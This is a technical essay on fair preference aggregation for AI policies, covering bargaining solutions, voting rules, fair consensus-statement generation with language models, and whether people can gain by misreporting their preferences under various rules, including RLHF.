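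The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given a Gini index of exactly 0 in the five-person scenario. With these disagreement points, it makes the lowest normalised return as high as possible. If anyone had more than the lowest return, the AI could raise the lowest by moving a few visits from that person's warehouse to those of the worst-off, so everyone must have the same return.

This doesn't make the two bargaining solutions better rules, because each would score best on a measure that matches its own objective. Nash welfare and the Gini index are both functions of normalised returns, so they suit rules that work with normalised returns directly. Someone who prefers to judge how a policy treats people by quantiles would need to see everyone's quantiles, which the published comparison doesn't include.

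### How the rules were implemented

The Borda count's fairness in these results may also come partly from how Alamdari and colleagues computed it. Their shortcut, which protected Bob against nine people in the patrol example, gives each person at least the return at which that person's density of returns peaks. They remark that the Borda count tends to find fair outcomes although it isn't designed to be fair, but the version they tested has this minimum built in.

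The approval rules break ties by the highest sum of returns. If this sum uses raw returns, as the plain sum in the comparison does, the choice of policy again depends on the scale of people's rewards, and more so the lower $\alpha$ is. This would fit the results, since 0.8-approval gives less equal outcomes than 0.9-approval in both scenarios.

Neither scenario contains a lasting conflict between a majority and a minority. In the first, each person wants something different from everyone else. In the second, people's lists overlap at random, so a person who loses out on one warehouse will usually have another in common with several people. The rules differ most when nine people want one thing and one person wants another. The proportional veto core suits such cases, but Alamdari and colleagues didn't include it in the experiment.

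### A faster algorithm in the same environment

*Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI*, the ICLR 2026 paper that compares policies with mixtures of people's favourites, claims in its abstract that its algorithm achieves fairness "competitive" with the earlier method and needs orders of magnitude less computation and fewer samples. The abstract gives no figures for fairness, the quantile attained or running time. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the test used the same five warehouses with ten people.

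The new algorithm is plausibly much faster. Alamdari and colleagues used most of their computing time to evaluate 500,000 random policies for every person, and the new algorithm replaces these with mixtures of ten trained policies. But "competitive" normally means about as good, so the claim is more about speed than fairness. The two methods' quantiles also aren't comparable, because each method measures them against its own reference distribution.

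In the five-person scenario, maximising the lowest quantile under the new comparison would amount to using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, one of the missing baselines. Each person's favourite policy attends to their own warehouse and leaves the others in a permanent incident, so it gives that person a normalised return of 1 and everyone else almost 0. Among mixtures of these favourites, the quantile of a return $v$ is about $1-(1-v)^4$ for every person. Since this is the same increasing function for everyone, maximising the lowest quantile also maximises the lowest normalised return, which is what the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does here.

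### Writing one statement for several people

The same formulation can describe a language model that writes a text on behalf of a group. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. The transitions involve no chance, since the chosen token is added to the text. An end marker completes the statement.

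Blair and Larson represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's written opinion. They use the probability that the model gives each token as a sign of how well the token suits that person. In their illustration, one person favours solar power and another favours nuclear power. The statement "we should invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio" has a probability of $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ under the first person's model and $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$ under the second's. "Go nuclear" has a probability of 0.2 under the first and 0.6 under the second.

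Blair and Larson use two notions of fairness, one for lotteries over statements and one for a single statement. For a lottery $p$, person $i$'s utility $U_i(p)$ is the expected probability of the drawn statement under their model. The lottery is in the *ex-ante core* if no group $T$ has an alternative lottery $p'$ with

$$\frac{|T|}{n}\,U_i(p') \ge U_i(p) \quad\text{for every } i \in T,$$

and a strict inequality for at least one member. Like the proportional veto core, it gives groups power in proportion to their size. But a group's share here is a share of the lottery's probability, and the comparison uses the sizes of people's utilities instead of volumes.

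The lottery $p^*$ with the highest product of utilities is always in this core. Because $p^*$ maximises the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, moving slightly towards any other lottery $p'$ can't increase that sum, which means that

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{U_i(p')}{U_i(p^*)} \le n.$$

If a group $T$ could block $p^*$, each of its members would have a ratio of at least $n/|T|$, and at least one would have more. The group's ratios alone would then add up to more than $n$, which is impossible. In the earlier case where sixty people want site A visited and forty want site B, the same rule splits the visits 60 to 40, as the veto core does.

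The AI samples a statement from the lottery one token at a time. The probability of each next token is the total probability of the statements that continue with it, divided by the total probability of all statements that are still possible. This requires a list of every possible statement, and even with only two candidates for each token, there are about $10^{15}$ statements of fifty tokens. Blair and Larson therefore group tokens into chunks and consider fewer combinations. The guarantee then covers only the statements that remain, and they prove that the product of utilities can be arbitrarily far below what the full list would allow.

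The choice of utility is also questionable for real texts. If a person's model gives each token a probability of 0.35, a statement of 25 tokens is about 250 billion times as probable as one of 50 tokens, so a lottery that maximises the product of these utilities will strongly favour short statements, regardless of content. Blair and Larson tested the lottery only on artificial preferences over 81 possible statements. No group could block it, as the theorem implies. Groups could block a uniform lottery and the statement with the highest total utility, and blocking became easier as preferences became more polarised.

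### Scores for the worst-off person

For a single statement, Blair and Larson try to maximize the lowest log-probability under any person's model. They use two methods. *Finite lookahead* tries out short continuations before choosing each token, and *beam search* keeps a few of the best partial texts at each step. They then use the language model to polish the result.

The experiments score a statement by its *perplexity* under each person's model, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and report the highest value in the group. Lower scores are better. For example, a score of 2.87 means that the tokens had a geometric mean probability of about 35% under the least satisfied person's model.

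The main test used three questions, including whether we live in a golden age of democracy, and participants' opinions on them. Both came from research on the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements and refines them through critiques and voting. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, beam search scored 2.87 on average, finite lookahead 4.18, the best of four ordinary samples 6.35, and a version of the Habermas Machine run on the same model 9.67. The original Habermas Machine's statements scored 15.69, but a different model wrote them, which probably made them less predictable to Llama.

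Llama also produced the probabilities that guided the search, so the search methods were optimising the same score that Blair and Larson used to compare them. The appendix to the longer version, Blair and Larson (2025), contains a harder test on five questions, in which Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements and both Gemma and Llama scored them. GPT-4.1 also ranked the six statements from each person's point of view. The last column gives the worst rank that a statement received, averaged over questions and runs.

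| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 samples | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 samples | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 samples | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Habermas Machine, 5 candidates | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Taking the best of 50 samples did better than both search methods on all three measures. Under Llama's scoring, even the best of five samples did better than both. Most of beam search's advantage therefore seems to come from finding phrases to which the guiding model assigns high probability, rather than statements that suit the people. Widening the beam from four partial texts to eight made the results worse on every measure. Blair and Larson suspect that the search discards good statements too early because it scores them by their openings.

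Another experiment used 41 opinions about how to improve Bowling Green and the surrounding Warren County. Beam search scored 3.29, and the best of four samples scored 6.17. The experiment shows that the method can handle more people, but it adds little to the comparison because it was a single run and Llama was again both guide and judge.

Blair and Larson tested how well the models represent the people with 42 participants who had written down their views on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. The model's probabilities matched the ratings better when it received more of a participant's text, but Blair and Larson describe the correlation as "still somewhat low" even with the full text. No participants rated the generated statements, so the experiments show how to satisfy a group of language models that imitate people, and the people themselves might not be satisfied. Blair and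 Larson recommend using the statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

The egalitarian objective also has the scale problem that hurt the egalitarian rule in the warehouse experiments. If one person's model spreads its probability over many phrasings, it gives almost any statement a low probability, so that person looks badly treated. Using the same language model for everyone reduces the problem, but someone who writes unusually may still have more influence than someone who writes conventionally.

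### Untested uses

The consensus study aggregates preferences in an environment far too large to list, but it uses products and minimums of utilities, not quantiles. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published work that uses a volume-based rule to train a large language model. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states and actions will require better algorithms. They leave continuous environments, and environments that the AI must learn about as it acts, to future work.

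Methods based on welfare functions are more developed. In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted several standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms to their generalised Gini objective and tested them in three domains. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds fairness to a trained AI. It leaves the original policy unchanged and trains only a second network, which estimates how each action would affect a welfare function. The AI uses both the policy and these estimates to choose actions, and the designer can set the weight given to fairness. There is no equally simple method for quantiles, because they first require an estimate of how each person's returns are distributed over the reference policies.

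The published tests of the volume-based rules also don't use reward functions inferred from real people. Inferred reward functions may contain errors that distort a person's ranking of policies. A useful next experiment, which would need no new algorithm, could keep the five warehouses, infer the reward functions from simulated choices with realistic mistakes, add a scenario with nine people against one, and include the two bargaining solutions and the rescaled sum.

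## Can people gain by misreporting what they want?

All the rules so far take people's reward functions as given. If Ann knows how a rule works, she may get a higher expected return under her true reward function by reporting a different one. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain this way, whatever the others report.

Few ordinary voting rules are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers rules that accept any rankings of three or more options and choose one winner without using chance. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) restates the theorem to say that such a rule is strategyproof only if it always elects one fixed voter's favourite or excludes some options from ever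 winning. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for policy aggregation. The theorem doesn't directly settle their conjecture, because an AI can randomise and reward functions contain more than a ranking of finitely many options.

### A lie that pays

The max-quantile rule, which makes the lowest quantile as high as possible, is not strategyproof. In the patrol example, the long route is worth 0.6 to both Ann and Bob, and the rule selects it every day. Suppose Ann reports that it is worth only $r$ to her, with $r$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The long route's quantile for her then appears to be $r$, so the rule compensates her by sending the patrol to site A on a share $x$ of days. The apparent quantiles are

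$$1-(1-r)(1-x)^2 \;\text{ for Ann} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\,(1-x)^2 \;\text{ for Bob},$$

and they are equal when $(1-x)^2 = 1/(1.6-r)$.

| Value that Ann reports | Site A | Long route | Site B | Ann's true return | Bob's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the truth) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 0.41 | 8% | 92% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 0.43 | 0.57 |

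Ann gains by understating the value of the compromise, but only up to a point. If she reports less than 0.4, some mixture of the two sites appears better for both people than the long route. The AI then stops using the route, and Ann loses a compromise she actually likes. She needs to know roughly what Bob will report in order to lie well.

Bob can lie too. If both report 0.41, the coin toss between the sites looks better for both than the long route, so each gets a true return of 0.5. Each would prefer to be the only liar, but both do worse if both lie than if both are honest.

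Ann could gain much more under the plain sum of rewards, where doubling her reported numbers raises her return from 0.6 to 1. Her gain also depends on which policies the rule uses for comparison. If it compares policies with mixtures of people's favourites instead of the whole polytope, a report of 0.41 raises her return to 0.66.

The fairness guarantee limits how much an honest person can lose when others lie. The centroid of the triangle has a quantile of at least 4/9 for everyone, whatever reward functions they report. The max-quantile rule maximizes the lowest reported quantile, so an honest Ann always gets a quantile of at least 4/9, which is a return of 0.52, whatever Bob reports.

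### Testing the conjecture with one state

With a single state, a policy is a lottery over actions, and a reward function gives the value of each action. People compare lotteries by their expected value. This is the setting of a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished paper of 1980. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, state it for three or more options and any number of people. Each person's utilities run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and the best option is unique. The rule may use all of these numbers and may return any lottery. The theorem requires two things of it:

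- It must be strategyproof.
- It must satisfy *unanimity*: if everyone has the same favourite, the rule chooses it with probability 1.

Only *random dictatorships* meet both requirements. A random dictatorship draws one person at random and chooses that person's favourite. Each person $i$ has a fixed probability $w_i$ of being drawn, whatever anyone reports.

The first part of Dutta and colleagues' proof shows why the rule can't choose compromises. Suppose Ann's favourite is $a$ and Bob's is $b$, but Bob's reward is 1 for $b$ and $1-\eta$ for $a$, where $\eta$ is tiny. By unanimity, Bob can get $a$ for certain by claiming it is his favourite, so reporting honestly must give him an expected reward of at least $1-\eta$. As $\eta$ shrinks, this forces nearly all the probability onto $a$ and $b$. Ann's rewards for options other than $a$ can't affect how the rule divides the probability between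 the two, because if they did, she would report whichever rewards gave $a$ the largest share. The rest of the proof extends these fixed shares to all other reports.

One step of this proof has a gap. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) explain in an erratum to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* that they exchanged two limits without justification, and they offer several extra assumptions that would repair the step. One is that an option everybody ranks last gets no probability. A Pareto optimal rule satisfies this, since moving the probability to someone's favourite would help that person and hurt nobody. Hylland's original proof also takes a different route.

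With one state and at least three actions, a rule that is both strategyproof and Pareto optimal must be a dictatorship. Suppose a random dictatorship chooses Ann with probability $w$ and Bob with probability $1-w$, both positive. If they want different sites, their returns are $w$ and $1-w$. If each values the long route at more than both $w$ and $1-w$, both prefer it to the lottery, so the lottery is not Pareto optimal. The only way to avoid this in every case is to give one person a probability of 1.

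This confirms the conjecture for rules that have to work in every environment, as those of Alamdari and colleagues do. The result need not hold for a rule that only has to work in one particular environment. Suppose there are several states with two actions each, and the next state is random whatever the AI does. The AI could choose the action in each state by majority vote. Each person's return is then a sum of separate amounts from the states, so nobody gains by voting against their own preference in any of them. This rule is strategyproof and satisfies unanimity, but it is not a random dictatorship.

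Majority voting in each state isn't Pareto optimal, though. Suppose there are three people and three equally frequent states. In each state, a different person gains 3 if the AI acts, and the other two gain 1 each if it waits. The majority makes the AI wait in all three states, which gives each person a total of 2, but acting in all three would give each person 3. Hylland's theorem leaves open whether a strategyproof and Pareto optimal rule for environments like this one has to be a dictatorship.

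The theorem also doesn't cover ties, which are common in policy aggregation because a person often has many equally good policies. A natural extension of random dictatorship puts people in a random order and lets each one narrow the remaining options down to their favourites. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example with four people and four options where this procedure chooses the options with probabilities 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12. All four people would prefer an even lottery between the first two. Brandl et al. also prove that, with at least four people and four options, every extension that treats all people alike and all options alike either is inefficient in this way or gives someone a clear opportunity to gain by misreporting.

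### Random dictatorship as a policy

In a larger environment, random dictatorship with equal weights averages everyone's favourite policies. This is the same average mentioned earlier with the veto core, and it gives each person a normalised return of at least $1/n$. A person's report affects only her own share of the average, so she always does best by reporting her true favourite.

Random dictatorship also needs much less information than quantiles do, because the AI only has to know one favourite policy for each person.

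With sixty people for site A, forty for site B and no long route, random dictatorship splits the visits 60 to 40, as the veto core does. Random dictatorship does worse when there is a good compromise. It gives Ann and Bob 0.5 each, even when the long route is available and would give them 0.6 each. If nine people want site A and only Bob wants site B, the nine get 0.9 each and Bob gets 0.1. Visiting site A on three days out of four and taking the long route on the fourth would still give the nine 0.9 each, but would raise Bob's return to 0.15.

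The loss can be much larger. Dutta and colleagues describe a thousand people who each have a different favourite but all agree on the second-best option. Random dictatorship never chooses that option. If each person values their own favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99 and everyone else's favourite at 0, each gets 0.001 on average instead of 0.99, and the total return falls from 990 to 1. This is almost the worst possible case, since with normalised returns random dictatorship always gives a total of at least 1 and no policy can give more than $n$, which is 1,000 here.

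### Buying back some of the compromise

Hylland's theorem depends on allowing people to be almost indifferent between their two best options. Dutta and colleagues construct a rule for two people and three options that works if neither person values their middle option above $1-\eta$. When the two people have different favourites and both value the remaining option at 0.5 or more, the rule can choose that option with probability up to $\eta/(1+\eta)$, which goes to zero as $\eta$ does. In the patrol example, $\eta = 0.4$ allows the long route on two days out of seven, which raises each person's return from 0.5 to 0.53.

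This rule responds to strength of preference only by switching abruptly at 0.5. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) proves that a strategyproof rule satisfying a continuity condition can use only people's rankings. A rule that adjusts smoothly to how much Ann likes the compromise therefore gives her a reason to misreport it.

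Lederer requires only that people whose preferences belong to a chosen set cannot gain by lying. One of his rules chooses an option with certainty if all but at most $k$ people have it as their favourite, and otherwise chooses the favourite of a randomly drawn person. Under this rule, nobody can gain by lying about their ranking if the gap in value between their first and second choices is at least $k$ times the gap between their second and last choices. For $k=1$, this means the second choice is worth at most 0.5 on a scale where the last choice is worth 0 and the favourite is worth 1.

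To see where the condition comes from, suppose eight of ten people favour site A, one favours site B, and Carol favours the long route. Site A is worth $v$ to her and site B is worth nothing. If she is honest, her expected return is $0.8v + 0.1$. If she claims to favour site A, the rule is certain to choose it and she gets $v$. She therefore gains by misreporting exactly when $v > 0.5$.

Lederer also proves that if people may be nearly indifferent between their two best options, a strategyproof rule that never chooses dominated options can't guarantee an option favoured by $\ell$ of $n$ people a probability much above $\ell/n$. Lying is therefore easiest to prevent when people's second choices are much worse than their first, but then a compromise also gains them little.

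### When the AI learns from behaviour

Alamdari and colleagues reply that manipulation would be difficult if the AI inferred reward functions from behaviour. Ann would have to mislead the AI through her actions rather than by typing in a false number, and the false reward function it inferred would have to produce a better collective policy for her.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study this situation. In an *assistance game*, a robot helps a human whose reward function it doesn't know at first, and both want the same outcome. With several humans, each wants the robot to learn a function that favours them. In the version closest to policy aggregation, people first demonstrate what they want, and then the robot acts to maximise a measure of their joint welfare. Person $i$ chooses a demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

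$$\lambda\,R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\tau_{\text{robot}})\big],$$

where $\tau_{\text{robot}}$ is what the robot does after seeing all the demonstrations. The weight $\lambda$ measures how much the demonstration itself matters to the person relative to the robot's later behaviour. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, demonstrating is like casting a ballot, and Gibbard's impossibility results apply.

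A large $\lambda$ discourages lying. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, derives a threshold for $\lambda$ above which every aggregation rule is strategyproof. When the demonstration and the robot's behaviour are single actions, a person who gives a false demonstration loses at least $\lambda\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the gap between their best reward and the next best. They gain at most $M$, the highest possible reward, so lying never benefits them if $\lambda > M/\gamma$. For Ann, $M = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, so the threshold is 2.5.

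Fickinger and colleagues state the same bound for demonstrations of many steps, but it is too low in that case. A person who gives a false demonstration may lose something in only one step but improve the robot's behaviour in all $T$ steps, so the bound has to be at least $T$ times as high.

An AI that learns from a few demonstrations and then acts for years will be far below either threshold. Ten days of demonstrations before a thousand days of patrols give $\lambda = 0.01$. Even so, a smaller cost can deter some lies. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters who choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. Each voter's utilities, $u_1 \ge u_2 \ge u_3$, add up to 1. Lying can help only if the other two voters split between the voter's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie worth 1/3, and a vote for the second choice produces $u_2$.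 If voting for an option also means living with it for a while, the lie pays when

$$u_2 - \tfrac13 > \lambda\,(u_1-u_2).$$

The share of possible utilities that satisfy this is $1/(3+6\lambda)$. It falls from 1/3 at $\lambda = 0$ to 1/9 at $\lambda = 1$, the two values Fickinger and colleagues report. At $\lambda = 0.01$ it is still 33%.

A false demonstration does not always lower a person's own return. Suppose Ann directs the patrol herself and, as in the earlier model of noisy choices with $\beta = 1$, chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities of 49%, 18% and 33%. To make the AI infer that the long route is worth 0.41 to her instead of 0.6, she only has to use that route less often, changing the probabilities to 52%, 19% and 29%. Her return during the demonstration rises slightly, from 0.688 to 0.693, because most of the trips she moves off the long route go to her favourite site. No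 value of $\lambda$ therefore deters this lie.

Finding a good lie may not be hard either. Fickinger and colleagues study a common inference method that pools everyone's demonstrations and fits one reward function, so that the robot's behaviour matches the average demonstration on a list of features. A strategic person then only has to move the average to where they want it. Suppose the feature is the water level of the reservoir, a farmer wants it 80% full and a shore-dweller wants it 60% full. If both are honest, the average is 70%, but the farmer can raise it to 80% by keeping the reservoir completely full during the demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues show how to compute such a demonstration in polynomial time.

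In their test on a small grid, a strategic person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person wanted something similar, but by giving a false demonstration when their interests conflicted. The max-quantile rule keeps people's reward functions separate, so this calculation doesn't apply to it directly. With ten people and five warehouses, finding a lie that helps would probably take much more knowledge than Ann needs in the patrol example.

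Consequences outside the task can also deter people from misreporting. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, users had trained it to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences for the sender.

Fickinger and colleagues also design a procedure that reveals each person's full ranking of the actions. People take turns choosing actions, and the robot carries out an action only the first time a person picks it. Impatient people therefore pick their favourite first and work down. An action scores 1 for being someone's first pick, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. Half the time the robot chooses an action with probability proportional to its score, and otherwise it chooses uniformly at random.

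In the patrol example, this procedure gives Ann and Bob 0.53 each, more than random dictatorship does. Hylland's theorem doesn't apply to it because it violates unanimity. If both of them wanted site A most and site B least, the robot would choose site A only 44% of the time.

### Strategic annotators

Annotators who compare a language model's responses don't have to live with the response they pick, so for them $\lambda$ is zero. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues studied this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and showed that existing RLHF algorithms are not strategyproof. A single strategic annotator can reduce total welfare by an arbitrarily large amount. They also proved that, with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof algorithm must do $k$ times worse than the best policy in the worst case. Random dictatorship also does $k$ times worse in the example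 with a thousand people.

One algorithm fits a separate reward model to each annotator and combines the models by taking medians, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. Using medians limits the effect of exaggeration, because an annotator whose value is already above the median can't raise it by reporting a higher one. Under assumptions about how well the data cover the possible policies, the algorithm is approximately strategyproof and approaches the policy with the highest total welfare as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

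This kind of safeguard against lying doesn't protect minorities. If sixty people want the patrol at site A and forty want it at site B, the median reward is 1 for site A and 0 for site B, so the patrol goes to site A every day even if everyone tells the truth.
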